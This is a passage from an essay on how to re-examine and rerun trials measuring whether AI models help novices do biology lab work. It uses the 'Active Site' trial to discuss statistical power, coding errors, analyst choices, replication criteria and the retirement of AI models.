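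An independent statistician assigned people to arms with a public program. The program's random seeds were numbers broadcast by a US government service at times the team had registered in advance. Outsiders can repeat the assignment, so it would be very hard to steer the more capable recruits into one arm unnoticed. The arms could still differ by chance. Twelve people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against three in the internet arm. If a degree helped, this imbalance would slightly inflate the measured uplift, although the arms had similar laboratory experience. Dropout is a minor concern because the arms were similar, with 12 people in one and 13 in the other leaving early or missing too many sessions.

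The analysis code is public, which makes program errors (though not classification errors) easier to find if somebody looks for them.

### Faults that could remain

The biggest weakness is that so few participants succeeded. The planned success rates came from pilot work and were far too high for molecular cloning. They were 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. At the rates the team observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Low power doesn't bias the estimate, but anyone who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" may underestimate the uplift. Very hard tasks also push success rates in both arms towards zero, which leaves little room for a gap in percentage points.

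Participants had to pass the pipetting exercise, or spend ten days trying, before moving on, and only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Anyone stuck at one of these steps couldn't show whether AI would help with the later tasks, which would understate uplift there. On the other hand, half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, against day 45 for the internet arm, so a typical AI user had about three weeks left for virus production and a typical internet user about one. This could make AI look more useful for virus production than it is, although the time saved is a real benefit when the endpoint is all three tasks together.

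Trying to solve this by comparing only the people who reached virus production would create a new bias. If AI helps weaker participants get through cell culture, the AI users who reach virus production will be less capable on average than the people who reach it without AI, and the comparison will understate the uplift.

Participants could also choose how to divide their time among the tasks open to them. If the models gave clear instructions for cell culture and confusing ones for cloning, AI users might spend more of their sessions on cell culture and neglect cloning. That would overstate how much AI helps with cell culture and make it look less helpful for cloning than it is. The endpoint could be biased in either direction, because it requires completing all three tasks and participants might manage their time better or worse with AI.

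The AI models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, with 12 of the 39 sessions left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. If the new models were better, the results overstate what the June models could do and understate what people would have achieved with the August models from the start. The effect is probably small, because most of the work was over by then. One figure caption dates the arrival of GPT-5 to week 5, but 7 August falls in week 7. Anyone comparing the chat logs before and after the change would need to establish the correct date first.

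All participants had four hours of general training in using AI before random assignment. That is more than most novices get, so the trial may overstate what AI does for people with no training. But it probably understates what AI does for a determined person, who could practise for months. According to METR's post, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to ask what was going wrong. The true share may be lower, because the team couldn't export files uploaded to Claude and so counted only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models. It is also unclear whether uploading more images would have helped.

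The tasks were simpler than a real project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practised the stages separately without having to combine them into one project. The trial understates AI's help if AI is good at planning, buying equipment and combining the stages, but overstates how much that help matters in the end if novices would get stuck on this extra work with or without AI. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

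The organisers blocked every known AI tool in the internet arm, including the AI summaries in search results. Any AI use in this arm would make the measured uplift too small. People in this arm became more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them, which gave them a reason to cheat at home. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out those four didn't change any conclusion, but some of the 65 who denied using AI may have lied.

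If the blocking worked, the trial may overstate how much a chatbot adds. Both arms could read online forums but not post on them, and neither could email an expert. Outside the trial, a person without a chatbot can ask other people.

The two arms also worked in separate rooms. If one room had a more reliable instrument, or if people there picked up a useful trick by watching a neighbour, every result in that room would shift, and the shift would look like an effect of AI. This could make AI seem either more or less helpful than it was. Reanalysing the data could not fully separate the effect of the room from the effect of AI, but a rerun could have the arms swap rooms.

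Finally, the trial's result may have influenced whether the public saw it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, announces a study of this kind in *Latest from the FMF* and says that independent biosafety and security experts will review all its results in advance because they may be sensitive. A similar board weighed the risks of publishing the Active Site trial and approved publication. Such review is sensible, but a board has more reason to hold back a trial that finds a large uplift. The published wet-lab trials may therefore be more reassuring than the full set researchers have run, although this doesn't bias the Active Site result itself.

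## Re-examining the original data and records

Reanalysis usually takes the least effort of the three checks, because it needs no new participants. The Active Site trial took eight weeks of 153 people's time, but a few people with access to the files can recheck its results. They should work backwards from the published numbers, first rerunning the analysis code, then rebuilding the table of results that the code reads, and then checking whether each result went into the right category. Several analysts should work on the data only after these steps, because otherwise they will all analyse the same mistakes.

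### Rerunning the code

The second team runs the original code on the original data and compares the output with the paper. The code for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is public and comes with instructions for reproducing the analyses. If the results don't match, someone may have typed a number into the paper by hand, or the paper may describe an earlier version of the data.

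Even if rerunning the original code reproduces the published results, the code can still be wrong. A script that drops a week of data will drop the same week again, and its output will match the paper. To find such an error, somebody has to read the code line by line or, better, write new code from the analysis plan without looking at the original. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same typing mistake, though they may misread the plan in the same way.

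In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) organised checks of 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share their data and code. The checkers could reproduce the published results of more than 85% of the articles. They also found coding errors in about 25%, not counting minor problems such as a missing software package or a broken file path. This agrees with the earlier estimate of one article in four.

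Nobody seems to have run a similar project on uplift trials, so their error rate is unknown. The main result of the Active Site trial is fairly safe from coding errors, because anyone can recalculate it from four numbers (4 of 77 people against 5 of 76). The analysis of the furthest step each person reached and the model that pools all five tasks need much more code, so they deserve a closer check.

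### Rebuilding the table of results

The code starts from a table that lists whether each participant succeeded at each task. This table is based on instrument readings, DNA sequencing files from an outside company, laboratory notebooks, chat logs and records of internet use. The second team tries to reconstruct the table from these records without looking at the original.

Anyone re-examining the records should start with the entries that could change the result. Nine people reached the endpoint, and a few others probably came close by passing two of the three core tasks. A mistake about one of these people matters much more than a mistake about someone who never got past the pipetting exercise.

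The team can check whether each sample is matched to the right person. The samples were coded to keep the assessors blind, so if someone wrote down the wrong code, the result would be attributed to another participant, possibly one in the other arm. The team can look for such errors by comparing the dates in the notebooks with those in the instrument files.

The second team should also check how staff applied any exceptions to the rules. In the cloning task, for instance, the finished DNA had to match a target exactly, apart from a list of differences the organisers had agreed to ignore, such as known sequencing errors. The second team can apply that list to every submission and see whether the same people pass.

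Anyone can download the trial's preregistration and analysis plan, but an outside team may struggle to get the notebooks and chat logs. These contain personal information, and the participants were talking to AI models without the usual safety classifiers. For company model reports, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. A similar arrangement could work for a reanalysis.

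### Recoding outcomes blind

To recode an outcome, the second team writes down a rule, hides which arm each participant was in, and has two people apply the rule separately. Participants write things like "the chatbot suggested this" in their notebooks, so someone who isn't doing the coding has to remove remarks that reveal the arm first.

The team should also report how often the two coders agreed, which McCaslin and colleagues ask of companies that use human graders. The raw percentage can be misleading, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

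κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 54 of 60 notebooks, or 90%. If each passes half of the notebooks, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.8, which is good. If each passes 56 of the 60, they would agree 88% of the time by chance, so the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2.

A high kappa only means that the coders understood the rule in the same way. The rule can still be poor, as a reanalysis of the Active Site trial illustrates.

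### The cloning step in the Active Site trial

In November 2026 the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of part of the trial. In it, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues looked at how people in the AI arm chose their materials for the cloning task. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method of joining them, then join them in the laboratory. Choosing the pieces involves no laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this step because everything after it depended on it, they expected AI models to be able to help with it, and they could check the answers in the notebooks.

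Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The trial's organisers coded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. These figures seem to support the idea that hands-on skill is the barrier, since almost everyone who requested materials chose correctly and about four in five of those people then failed in the laboratory.

But people passed this step if the correct pieces were anywhere in their request, and many had also asked for several others. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the notebooks to find out which pieces and method each person used in their last attempt.

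| AI arm | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Right materials and right method | Not coded | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success at the hands-on step | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The change is clearest among the 48 people who requested materials but didn't complete the task. Under the original coding, four of them had the wrong materials and the other 44 seemed to have failed later. After the recoding, 31 had the wrong materials or the wrong method, and only 17 failed despite having both right.

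The organisers accurately called this step "Requested the correct materials", since all 56 people had done so. A reader would be wrong to conclude from this label that those people knew which materials were correct.

An exact rerun of the trial would probably repeat this error. The coding rule is part of the protocol, so the new graders would use it too, and new participants who weren't sure what they needed would again ask for extra pieces to be safe. The rerun might find that 55 of 60 people requested the correct materials and 13 completed the task. The two trials would seem to confirm each other, and a larger rerun would only make the misleading figure more precise. A grader's occasional slip is different because there is no reason for it to recur to the same extent and in the same direction.

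### How far to trust the 41%

With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval for the new success rate runs from about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate "could be as high as" 41%, because the people who used the wrong materials or method might have failed in the laboratory anyway. If all of them would have failed, the rate for the whole group returns to about 20%.

The true rate is probably below 41%. People who can work out which materials they need are likely to be more careful or more capable in the laboratory too, so the 29 may not be typical. Coding only each person's last attempt adds to the problem. Someone might have started with the right materials, failed at the laboratory work, concluded that the materials were to blame and switched to the wrong ones. The recoding counts this person as having chosen wrongly, although the first failure came from a lack of hands-on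 skill. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened.

The recoders also can't have been blind to the participants' arm, since they were studying AI users and reading their conversations with the models. This matters less than it would if they were judging quality, because it is usually clear whether a notebook entry lists the right pieces.

The reanalysis is not completely independent of the trial. Two of its four authors appear in the trial's acknowledgements, one for help with design and operations and the other for comments on the manuscript. SecureBio also had a view on the subject, and the post links to another SecureBio essay that calls the "tacit knowledge barrier" a myth. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire only through practice. None of this makes the counts wrong, but it would be useful for a third team to recode the same notebooks.

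Active Site does not seem to have replied publicly, and it may have little to dispute. The trial's paper had already reported that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for cloning. Months before the reanalysis, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

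### What the recoding means for uplift

The recoding changes the explanation of why AI users failed, but it does not change the measured uplift because it moved nobody from failure to success. In the AI arm, 12 of 77 people completed the cloning task, compared with 14 of 76 in the internet arm. The endpoint count is still four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm.

That explanation is still incomplete, because the recoded counts describe only the AI arm. The organisers coded requests from the internet arm by the same rule, so some of those people probably passed the step without knowing which pieces they needed. If recoding their notebooks left 40 people with the right materials and method, their success rate at the hands-on step would be 14 of 40, or 35%. AI would then seem to give people bad advice about materials but some help in the laboratory. If recoding left only 20 people,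 the rate would be 70%, and AI would seem to help people choose materials but hinder them afterwards, even though the measured uplift would be the same.

Two of the trial's other findings also rely on the original, lenient coding rule. The paper says that the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that AI users did better at every step of cloning except the last. If AI users requested more unnecessary pieces than the other participants did, perhaps because different models gave them conflicting answers, recoding both arms would shrink or reverse their lead at this step.

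Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future trials could find more uplift, since 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. If the 31 people with the wrong materials or method had received good advice and then succeeded at the 41% rate, there would have been about 13 more successes. The AI arm's success rate in cloning would then have been 32%, against 18% in the internet arm. If those 31 people had succeeded at a 20% rate, the AI arm's rate would have been only 23%. Both estimates are rough guesses about people who never received the good advice, and they cover one of the three core tasks.

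### Analyst choices in the same trial

Two competent analysts can get different answers from the same table, even if it has no errors. In the Active Site trial, this matters most for cell culture, the task with the strongest evidence of uplift.

The team preregistered a one-sided z-test to compare the arms. This test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are few successes, so the team replaced it with Fisher's exact test before unblinding. The change was sensible because the endpoint had nine successes in total, but it made no practical difference. The z-test would have given p = 0.64, and Fisher's test gave p = 0.759.

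But the team also used Fisher's test for the individual tasks, including cell culture, where success was not rare (95 of the 153 participants managed it). For cell culture, the ordinary z-test gives p = 0.042, which is significant, while Fisher's test gives 0.059, which isn't. The result also depends on the version of the z-test. The team used R, whose standard function for comparing proportions applies a small adjustment called a continuity correction by default. With it, the z-test also gives 0.059.

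Analysts also have to decide whose results to count. The main analysis included all 153 participants and counted those who left early as failures unless they had already succeeded. A second analysis included only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 80% of AI users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others, and p fell to 0.025.

| Participants | Analysis of cell culture | p |
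|---|---|---|
| All 153 | Fisher's test, one-sided (the main analysis) | 0.059 |
| All 153 | Fisher's test, two-sided | about 0.1 |
| All 153 | z-test, one-sided, no correction | 0.042 |
| All 153 | Time taken to succeed, one-sided | 0.012 |
| 128 full attenders | Fisher's test, one-sided | 0.025 |
| 128 full attenders | Fisher's test, two-sided | about 0.05 |

Analysing everyone preserves the random assignment. Attendance comes after assignment, and AI could affect it, for instance by encouraging struggling people to stay. But a risk assessor may care most about people who persist, which is a good reason to analyse only the full-attendance group. In this trial, leaving people out probably introduces little bias, because the two arms lost similar people. Of the 13 AI users outside the full-attendance group, 11 had failed at cell culture, as had 10 of the 12 from the internet arm.

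A sceptic could add that the team tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The team reasoned that each task measures a distinct skill. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment, would require p to be below 0.0125, so neither 0.059 nor 0.025 would count as significant.

After the trial ended but before unblinding, the team also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original value. They explained that participants had received only small amounts of one of the starting materials, and matched the new threshold to what staff could achieve. That seems reasonable, and they couldn't have chosen the threshold to favour one arm because they didn't know who was in which. The change could still affect the comparison. If AI helps people produce a little virus but not a lot, a lower threshold will detect uplift that a higher one would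 miss. A reanalyst with the original measurements can apply both thresholds and report both results.

The pooled estimate involves more choices than any of these. The figure of 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) is the predicted effect of AI on a typical task of this kind, including tasks nobody has tested. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Readers may come across both ranges because Active Site appears to use the second in its public summary.

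The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, in the internet arm's favour, but the statistical model's estimate is above 1. This is because the model assumes the five tasks have something in common and moves each task's estimate towards the average. AI users did better at four of the five, which raises the estimate for the core tasks. Someone who doubts that a pipetting exercise reveals much about assembling DNA could leave it out or pool the tasks less.

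The team tried four versions of the model and scored each on how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to, with higher scores being better. The version they chose scored −309.0, almost the same as the −310.8 for a version that treated the tasks as unrelated, so the data don't establish how much to pool results across tasks. Both did far better than two versions that ignored differences in skill between participants, which scored −362.7 and −364.9. According to the team, the pooled estimates were broadly similar in all four versions, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

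Brodeur and colleagues also measured how often such choices matter. Their teams ran 5,511 re-analyses with different but reasonable methods. The original findings held up in about 70% of them, but less often when the reanalysts changed the sample or redefined the outcome. Counting only full attenders and lowering a threshold are changes of these kinds.

### Giving the same data to many analysts

One person reanalyzing the data can only show that a different answer is possible. Researchers have given the same data to many teams to find out how much their answers vary.

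In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of players and referees from four European football leagues and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty of the teams found a significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and the quality ratings they gave each other's analyses didn't readily explain the differences in their results.

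Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. On three others only about 6% did, and on the remaining five between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's impression of those five would have depended on which team's paper they read. Many teams still had similar maps of brain activity and disagreed mainly about which parts of the map counted as significant.

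The cell-culture results follow the same pattern. The p-values in the table range from 0.012 to about 0.1, but AI users lead by 14 percentage points among all participants and by 17 among full attenders. Thirty teams analysing this task would probably disagree about whether the result was significant but largely agree on the size of the gap. On the endpoint, there were four successes against five, so it is hard to imagine a reasonable analysis finding a significant advantage for AI.

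Uplift trials should produce less disagreement than the football study. The teams analysing that study's data had to decide which differences between players to adjust for, such as position or league, and random assignment makes most such adjustments unnecessary. Teams may also disagree partly because they understand the question differently. An organiser can reduce this by asking something precise, such as how many percentage points access to AI added to the share of people who completed cell culture within eight weeks. Labelling the arms A and B would also help, so that the analysts don't know which one had AI.

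Having many analysts does not protect against mistakes in the data they all use. If 70 teams had received the original cloning table, all 70 would have assumed that 56 people had the right materials.

### What nobody recorded

A reanalysis can't recover information the organisers never collected. The notebooks list the materials people used but don't show how well they handled them. It may therefore be impossible to establish why the 17 people who had the right materials and method still failed. The chat logs also lack the files participants uploaded to Claude.

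Reasoning ability was the only characteristic that clearly predicted success at cell culture in the trial's subgroup analyses, so an analyst might want to check whether the arms were equally capable at the start. The reasoning scores are only partly useful for this because participants took the test at the end of the study. By then, eight weeks of working with or without AI could have affected how hard they tried, and 26 of the 153 participants did not take it.

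Records also can't show what people would have done under other conditions. The logs may contain bad advice someone received, but they can't show whether that person would have succeeded with good advice. Comparing heavy and light users of AI doesn't solve this, because participants chose how much to use it. Those who struggled may have asked the models more questions, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

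Finally, a reanalysis uses only the original participants' data. If the more capable people ended up in one arm by chance, the trial's result would be wrong even if all the records were accurate and the code was correct. Detecting that error requires new participants.

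## Rerunning the same protocol with new participants

Nobody seems to have rerun an uplift trial in biology yet, so the Active Site trial is again the example. Anyone who reran it would have to decide which parts to copy, and some parts can no longer be copied.

### What to keep the same

The second team should copy the entry rules, tasks, materials, pass marks, AI training, AI access and scoring. It should also recruit people with similar backgrounds, because the entry rules alone do not guarantee this. Half of the participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* came from biology-related fields. A group of literature students would meet the same limit on laboratory experience but might do worse in both arms. Active Site also paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, so a rerun with unpaid volunteers would probably have more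 dropouts.

The second team should copy the protocol as Active Site ran it, not as it first wrote it. On the second day, Active Site added an easier pass mark for the pipetting exercise because so few participants were passing. It also reduced the amount of DNA that the cloning task required, because the kits it supplied couldn't yield more. If the second team kept the lowered threshold for virus production but supplied more of the scarce starting material, the task would be easier than it was in 2025.

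A new team is more likely than the original one to discover what a protocol leaves out, because it has only the written description to follow. Zwaan and colleagues quote the psychologist Knight Dunlap, who pointed out in 1926 that people who repeat their own experiment may follow their old habits instead of their description. But in *A New Etiquette for Replication* (2014), Daniel Kahneman argued that replicators must consult the original authors, because published methods omit details that can affect behaviour, such as the exact wording of instructions. A second team can draft its protocol from the published documents, then ask Active Site about whatever is unclear and publish its questions.

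### What has changed since 2025

Some parts of a study go out of date. Zwaan and colleagues give the example of a current-events quiz from the 1980s that asks for the capital of Germany. A direct replication would use updated questions, because the old answers are now wrong.

It is often less clear whether an old procedure still works as it did originally. In 1983, researchers asked Germans how much television they watched. People who chose from a scale of high values reported watching more than those who chose from a scale of low values. The Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories reran a set of psychology studies, used the same scales 30 years later. Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack (2014), in *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?*, objected that Americans now watched about five hours a day, so both scales were low for them. The project's organisers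 replied that most of their participants were students, who watch less, and that the effect was almost identical to the original (0.51 standard deviations, against 0.50). The objection was reasonable, but the difference in viewing habits doesn't seem to have affected the result.

The novices available for uplift trials are changing as more people use AI. By June 2025, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023, according to a Pew survey cited in the Active Site paper. Recruits who use chatbots every day may benefit more from AI help in a trial. Active Site found no clear sign that earlier experience with AI changed how much it helped with cell culture (p = 0.12), but a trial of 153 people is too small to detect anything but a large difference. Researchers who rerun the trial should ask recruits the same questions about past AI use, so that readers can see how far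 the two groups differ.

The internet arm is changing too. The organisers can block chatbots and AI summaries, but they can't remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages. If this text is useful, it will help the internet arm and shrink the measured uplift. The web also now contains the trial's own paper and other people's accounts of what its participants got wrong. The second team would have to block these pages in both arms, and models trained since they were published may have learned from them anyway.

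### Which of the models are still available

In the AI arm, Claude models produced about 26% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process), Google's Gemini 2.5 models 33% and OpenAI's models 42%.

| Models in the trial | Public access through the developer's API |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Ended 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (last five sessions only) | Ended 5 August 2026 |
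| o3, and GPT-5 (last 12 sessions only) | Ends 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Ends 14 January 2027 |

Make, a software company, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that requests their software sent to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through the API would return errors after that date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records the notice for Opus 4.1, and So Websites, a web company, gives its retirement date. The later dates come from OpenAI. A team repeating the trial would also need to ask Google about Gemini 2.5.

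These dates left little time for a rerun. Active Site published its paper on 18 February 2026. Anthropic told developers on 14 April that it would retire Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June, so an eight-week trial had to start within six days to finish in time. A trial of the same length with o3 or GPT-5 had to start by mid-October.

Even when a model is still available through the API, the API doesn't reproduce the chat product that participants used. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February. A team that uses these models through the API has to supply its own chat window, image uploads and web search, and any of these could make the AI more or less helpful to a novice.

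Retirement doesn't have to end access. Anthropic retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, but still offers it to paying subscribers. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Microsoft's Azure cloud service also hosts OpenAI's models and, according to Private DevOps, retires them on its own schedule. An outside team would need the companies' cooperation to rerun this trial anyway, because the participants used models without safety classifiers, which aren't available through ordinary public access. The team could ask for the retired models at the same time. A company that cites an uplift trial as evidence of safety should probably agree in advance to keep the model available for a rerun.

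### The same models or current ones

A rerun with the 2025 models would test whether Active Site's result was right, but most risk assessors want to know whether its conclusion still holds, which would take a rerun with current models. If that rerun found a large uplift, readers couldn't tell whether the first trial had missed something or the models had improved. They would have good reason to suspect that the models had improved, since Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes that misled people in the cloning task.

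If a rerun with current models also found no difference, it would support the original null result. Older models that are worse at biology are unlikely to have helped novices more, unless they were easier to use. A positive result with current models would not contradict the original finding.

The best design would have three arms: internet only, internet plus the 2025 models, and internet plus current models. Comparing the first two arms would repeat the original trial. Comparing the two AI arms would measure how much the models have improved, among people recruited together and working in the same laboratory. If each arm were the same size as in the original trial, the study would need about 230 people.

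Rerunning the internet arm can still be useful if the old models are unavailable. If 20 of 76 people in that arm completed the core tasks without AI, compared with five in the original trial, something other than the AI models must have changed, perhaps the recruits, the laboratory or the web.

Participants in Active Site's trial got two new models partway through because that was when the companies released them. Copying that timing would be odd. A second team would do better to fix the list of models at the start, and few people would call that a different experiment.

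### What a second null result would add

A rerun is good at exposing a chance result if it is large enough. The Active Site trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (success rates of about 12% and 6.6%). If that is the true effect, a rerun of the same size would miss it about 64% of the time, and two independent trials of that size would both miss it about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64).

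If AI makes no difference, each trial has at least a 95% chance of finding no significant advantage for it, so both will find none at least 90% of the time. Two null results are therefore about 2.2 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it has this effect (90% against 41%). Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 69% confident that AI makes no difference, which is weak support given the effort of running two eight-week trials.

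Two null results would be much better evidence against a larger effect. The trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%), so two such trials would both miss an effect of that size only 7% of the time. If that were the only alternative to no effect, the same person would be about 93% confident after two null results that AI had no effect.

These calculations assume that the trials fail independently, which they won't if the tasks are too hard for nearly everyone.

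A small rerun could also mislead people about cell culture, where AI users led by 14 percentage points. Even if AI helps by exactly that much, about half of all reruns of the same size would show no statistically significant advantage and would look like failures to replicate a true result.

### Local accidents and missing steps

Besides chance findings, a rerun can expose accidents that affected only the first trial, such as one arm having a better instrument in its room or a staff member giving hints. These are less likely to recur in another laboratory with other staff. But a different result in the second laboratory could also come from a lasting difference between the sites, such as how capable the local recruits are. Results in the Many Labs television study varied no more between laboratories than chance would predict, but nobody knows whether results from an uplift trial would be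 as consistent.

Planning a rerun can reveal steps missing from the original protocol. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its final results in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None was described in enough detail for the team to design a rerun without asking the original authors, who were unhelpful or didn't reply for about a third of the experiments. The project finished 50 experiments from 23 papers, and the median effect in the reruns was 85% smaller than in the originals. The finished experiments may not be typical of the ones the project dropped, so this figure doesn't describe all 53 papers.

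Active Site has published much more than most of those laboratories had. But participants had no written procedure to follow, so their results partly depended on things that are hard to write down, such as how quickly staff replaced spoiled materials and what they said when someone couldn't find equipment.

### Judging a rerun by more than significance

The Reproducibility Project in psychology reran 100 studies from three leading journals, generally using the original materials and advice from the original authors. Judged by statistical significance, 36% of the reruns succeeded. Across all the reruns, effects were on average about half as large as in the original studies, and 47% of the original estimates fell within the rerun's 95% confidence interval. Zwaan and colleagues describe a wide dispute over which criterion to use and how faithful the reruns were.

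Failed reruns can also contain mistakes. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* re-examined one from this project, about women's preference for single men over attached ones, and found reporting and coding errors in the data. It attributes the failure to confounds in the rerun, not to these errors. Its author also co-wrote the original study, so readers may want an independent assessment. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, add that a failed replication attracts more attention and does more for a researcher's career than a successful one. The team that reruns an uplift trial should therefore preregister its analysis, as the original team should.

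Statistical significance is a poor criterion for a successful replication because it treats results on either side of an arbitrary threshold as opposites. The blog post *Of course it's preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) reports a complaint by Bak-Coleman and Devezer about a project that counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the expected direction. Earlier definitions were based on whether the two results were consistent with each other.

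Uri Simonsohn proposed a better test in his 2015 paper *Small Telescopes*. Suppose an astronomer claims to have found a planet with a small telescope, and a larger telescope then shows that anything there is too faint for the small one to have picked up. There might still be a planet, but the first astronomer had no good evidence for it. To apply Simonsohn's test, researchers calculate the effect size that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the rerun's estimate is significantly below this, the original study was too small to have detected whatever effect exists.

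In the invented trial from the first section, 10 of 50 people finished without AI and 20 of 50 with it. A trial of that size has about a 33% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 20% to 36%, so the benchmark is an uplift of 16 percentage points. Simonsohn recommends a rerun with 2.5 times as many people, or 125 per arm here. None of the following reruns finds a significant advantage for AI, but they lead to different conclusions.

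| People per arm | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Estimated uplift | Highest plausible uplift | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 13 | 6 points | 20 points | Too small to say |
| 125 | 25 | 29 | 3 points | 12 points | The first trial probably got it wrong |
| 125 | 25 | 38 | 10 points | 19 points | AI may well help, but less than the first trial found |

The highest plausible uplift is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Only in the second case is it below 16 points.

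This test is meant for an original study that found an effect, so it doesn't suit the Active Site trial's endpoint. For that endpoint, the second team should decide in advance what uplift would be large enough to worry about, then see whether the two trials together rule it out. If the rerun again found four successes in the AI arm and five in the internet arm, pooling the counts would lower the upper limit for the risk ratio from 2.6 to just under 2, which would barely rule out a doubling. Readers would learn more from this pooled result than from a statement that neither trial found a significant effect.

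### Repeating the wrong measure

Rerunning a protocol with new participants, however many times, won't correct a measure that doesn't measure what people think it does. Heit and Rotello (2018), in *Putting replication in its place*, warn that researchers who repeat studies without checking their statistical assumptions can become more confident in a wrong conclusion. Their warning draws on earlier work, including research on police line-ups.

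A witness sees the suspects one at a time in a sequential line-up and all together in a simultaneous one. Researchers compared the two methods by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. Across 72 tests from 23 laboratories, with 13,143 witnesses, this ratio was 7.7 for sequential line-ups and 5.8 for simultaneous ones. Psychologists recommended the sequential method, and about a third of American police precincts adopted it.

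But the ratio also rises when witnesses become more reluctant to pick anyone. Suppose witnesses identify a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, a ratio of 6. If the same witnesses become more cautious, the rates might fall to 40% and 4%, which raises the ratio to 10 even though their memories are no better. Later studies, with 5,411 people in total, asked witnesses how confident they were, which let researchers separate accuracy from caution. None of these studies found sequential line-ups more accurate, and all found some evidence that they were less accurate.

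Those 72 tests shared a measure but weren't exact reruns. The same problem arose in a project that did use exact reruns. Thirty-one laboratories repeated an experiment in which describing a criminal made witnesses worse at picking him out afterwards. When they learned that they had put the tasks in a slightly different order from the original, 22 of them ran it again, following the original more closely. Both rounds, with more than 4,000 people in total, found the effect. But because the criminal was in every line-up, as in the original, even an exact copy couldn't show whether describing him had harmed people's memories or made them less willing to choose.

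The same mistake could occur in an uplift trial. Suppose the endpoint is the number of real faults people find in a laboratory plan, and AI users list twice as many faults, both real and imaginary. They will score higher even if they are no better at telling real faults from imaginary ones. The trial and every exact rerun will show uplift, and the mistake will go unnoticed until someone counts the false alarms.

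Grice, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Four Bad Habits of Modern Psychologists*, found related problems when they reanalysed four studies from the psychology project, three of which had replicated. In one of those three, most participants had not behaved as the theory predicted. In another, the replicated effect came from a confound, and in the third, the effect was trivial.

A rerun also can't show whether the original task was a fair choice. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer discuss a study of their own that Many Labs repeated. People imagined seeing a man roll three dice, and thought he had been rolling longer if he got three sixes than if he got two sixes and a three. The effect was significant in 30 of 36 attempts. Monin and Oppenheimer were pleased, but say that no number of laboratories repeating this one scenario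 would have convinced them. They put more trust in another of their studies, in which a single laboratory tried 16 different situations and found the effect overall, though it was missing in some of them.

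## Having independent teams design their own study of the same question

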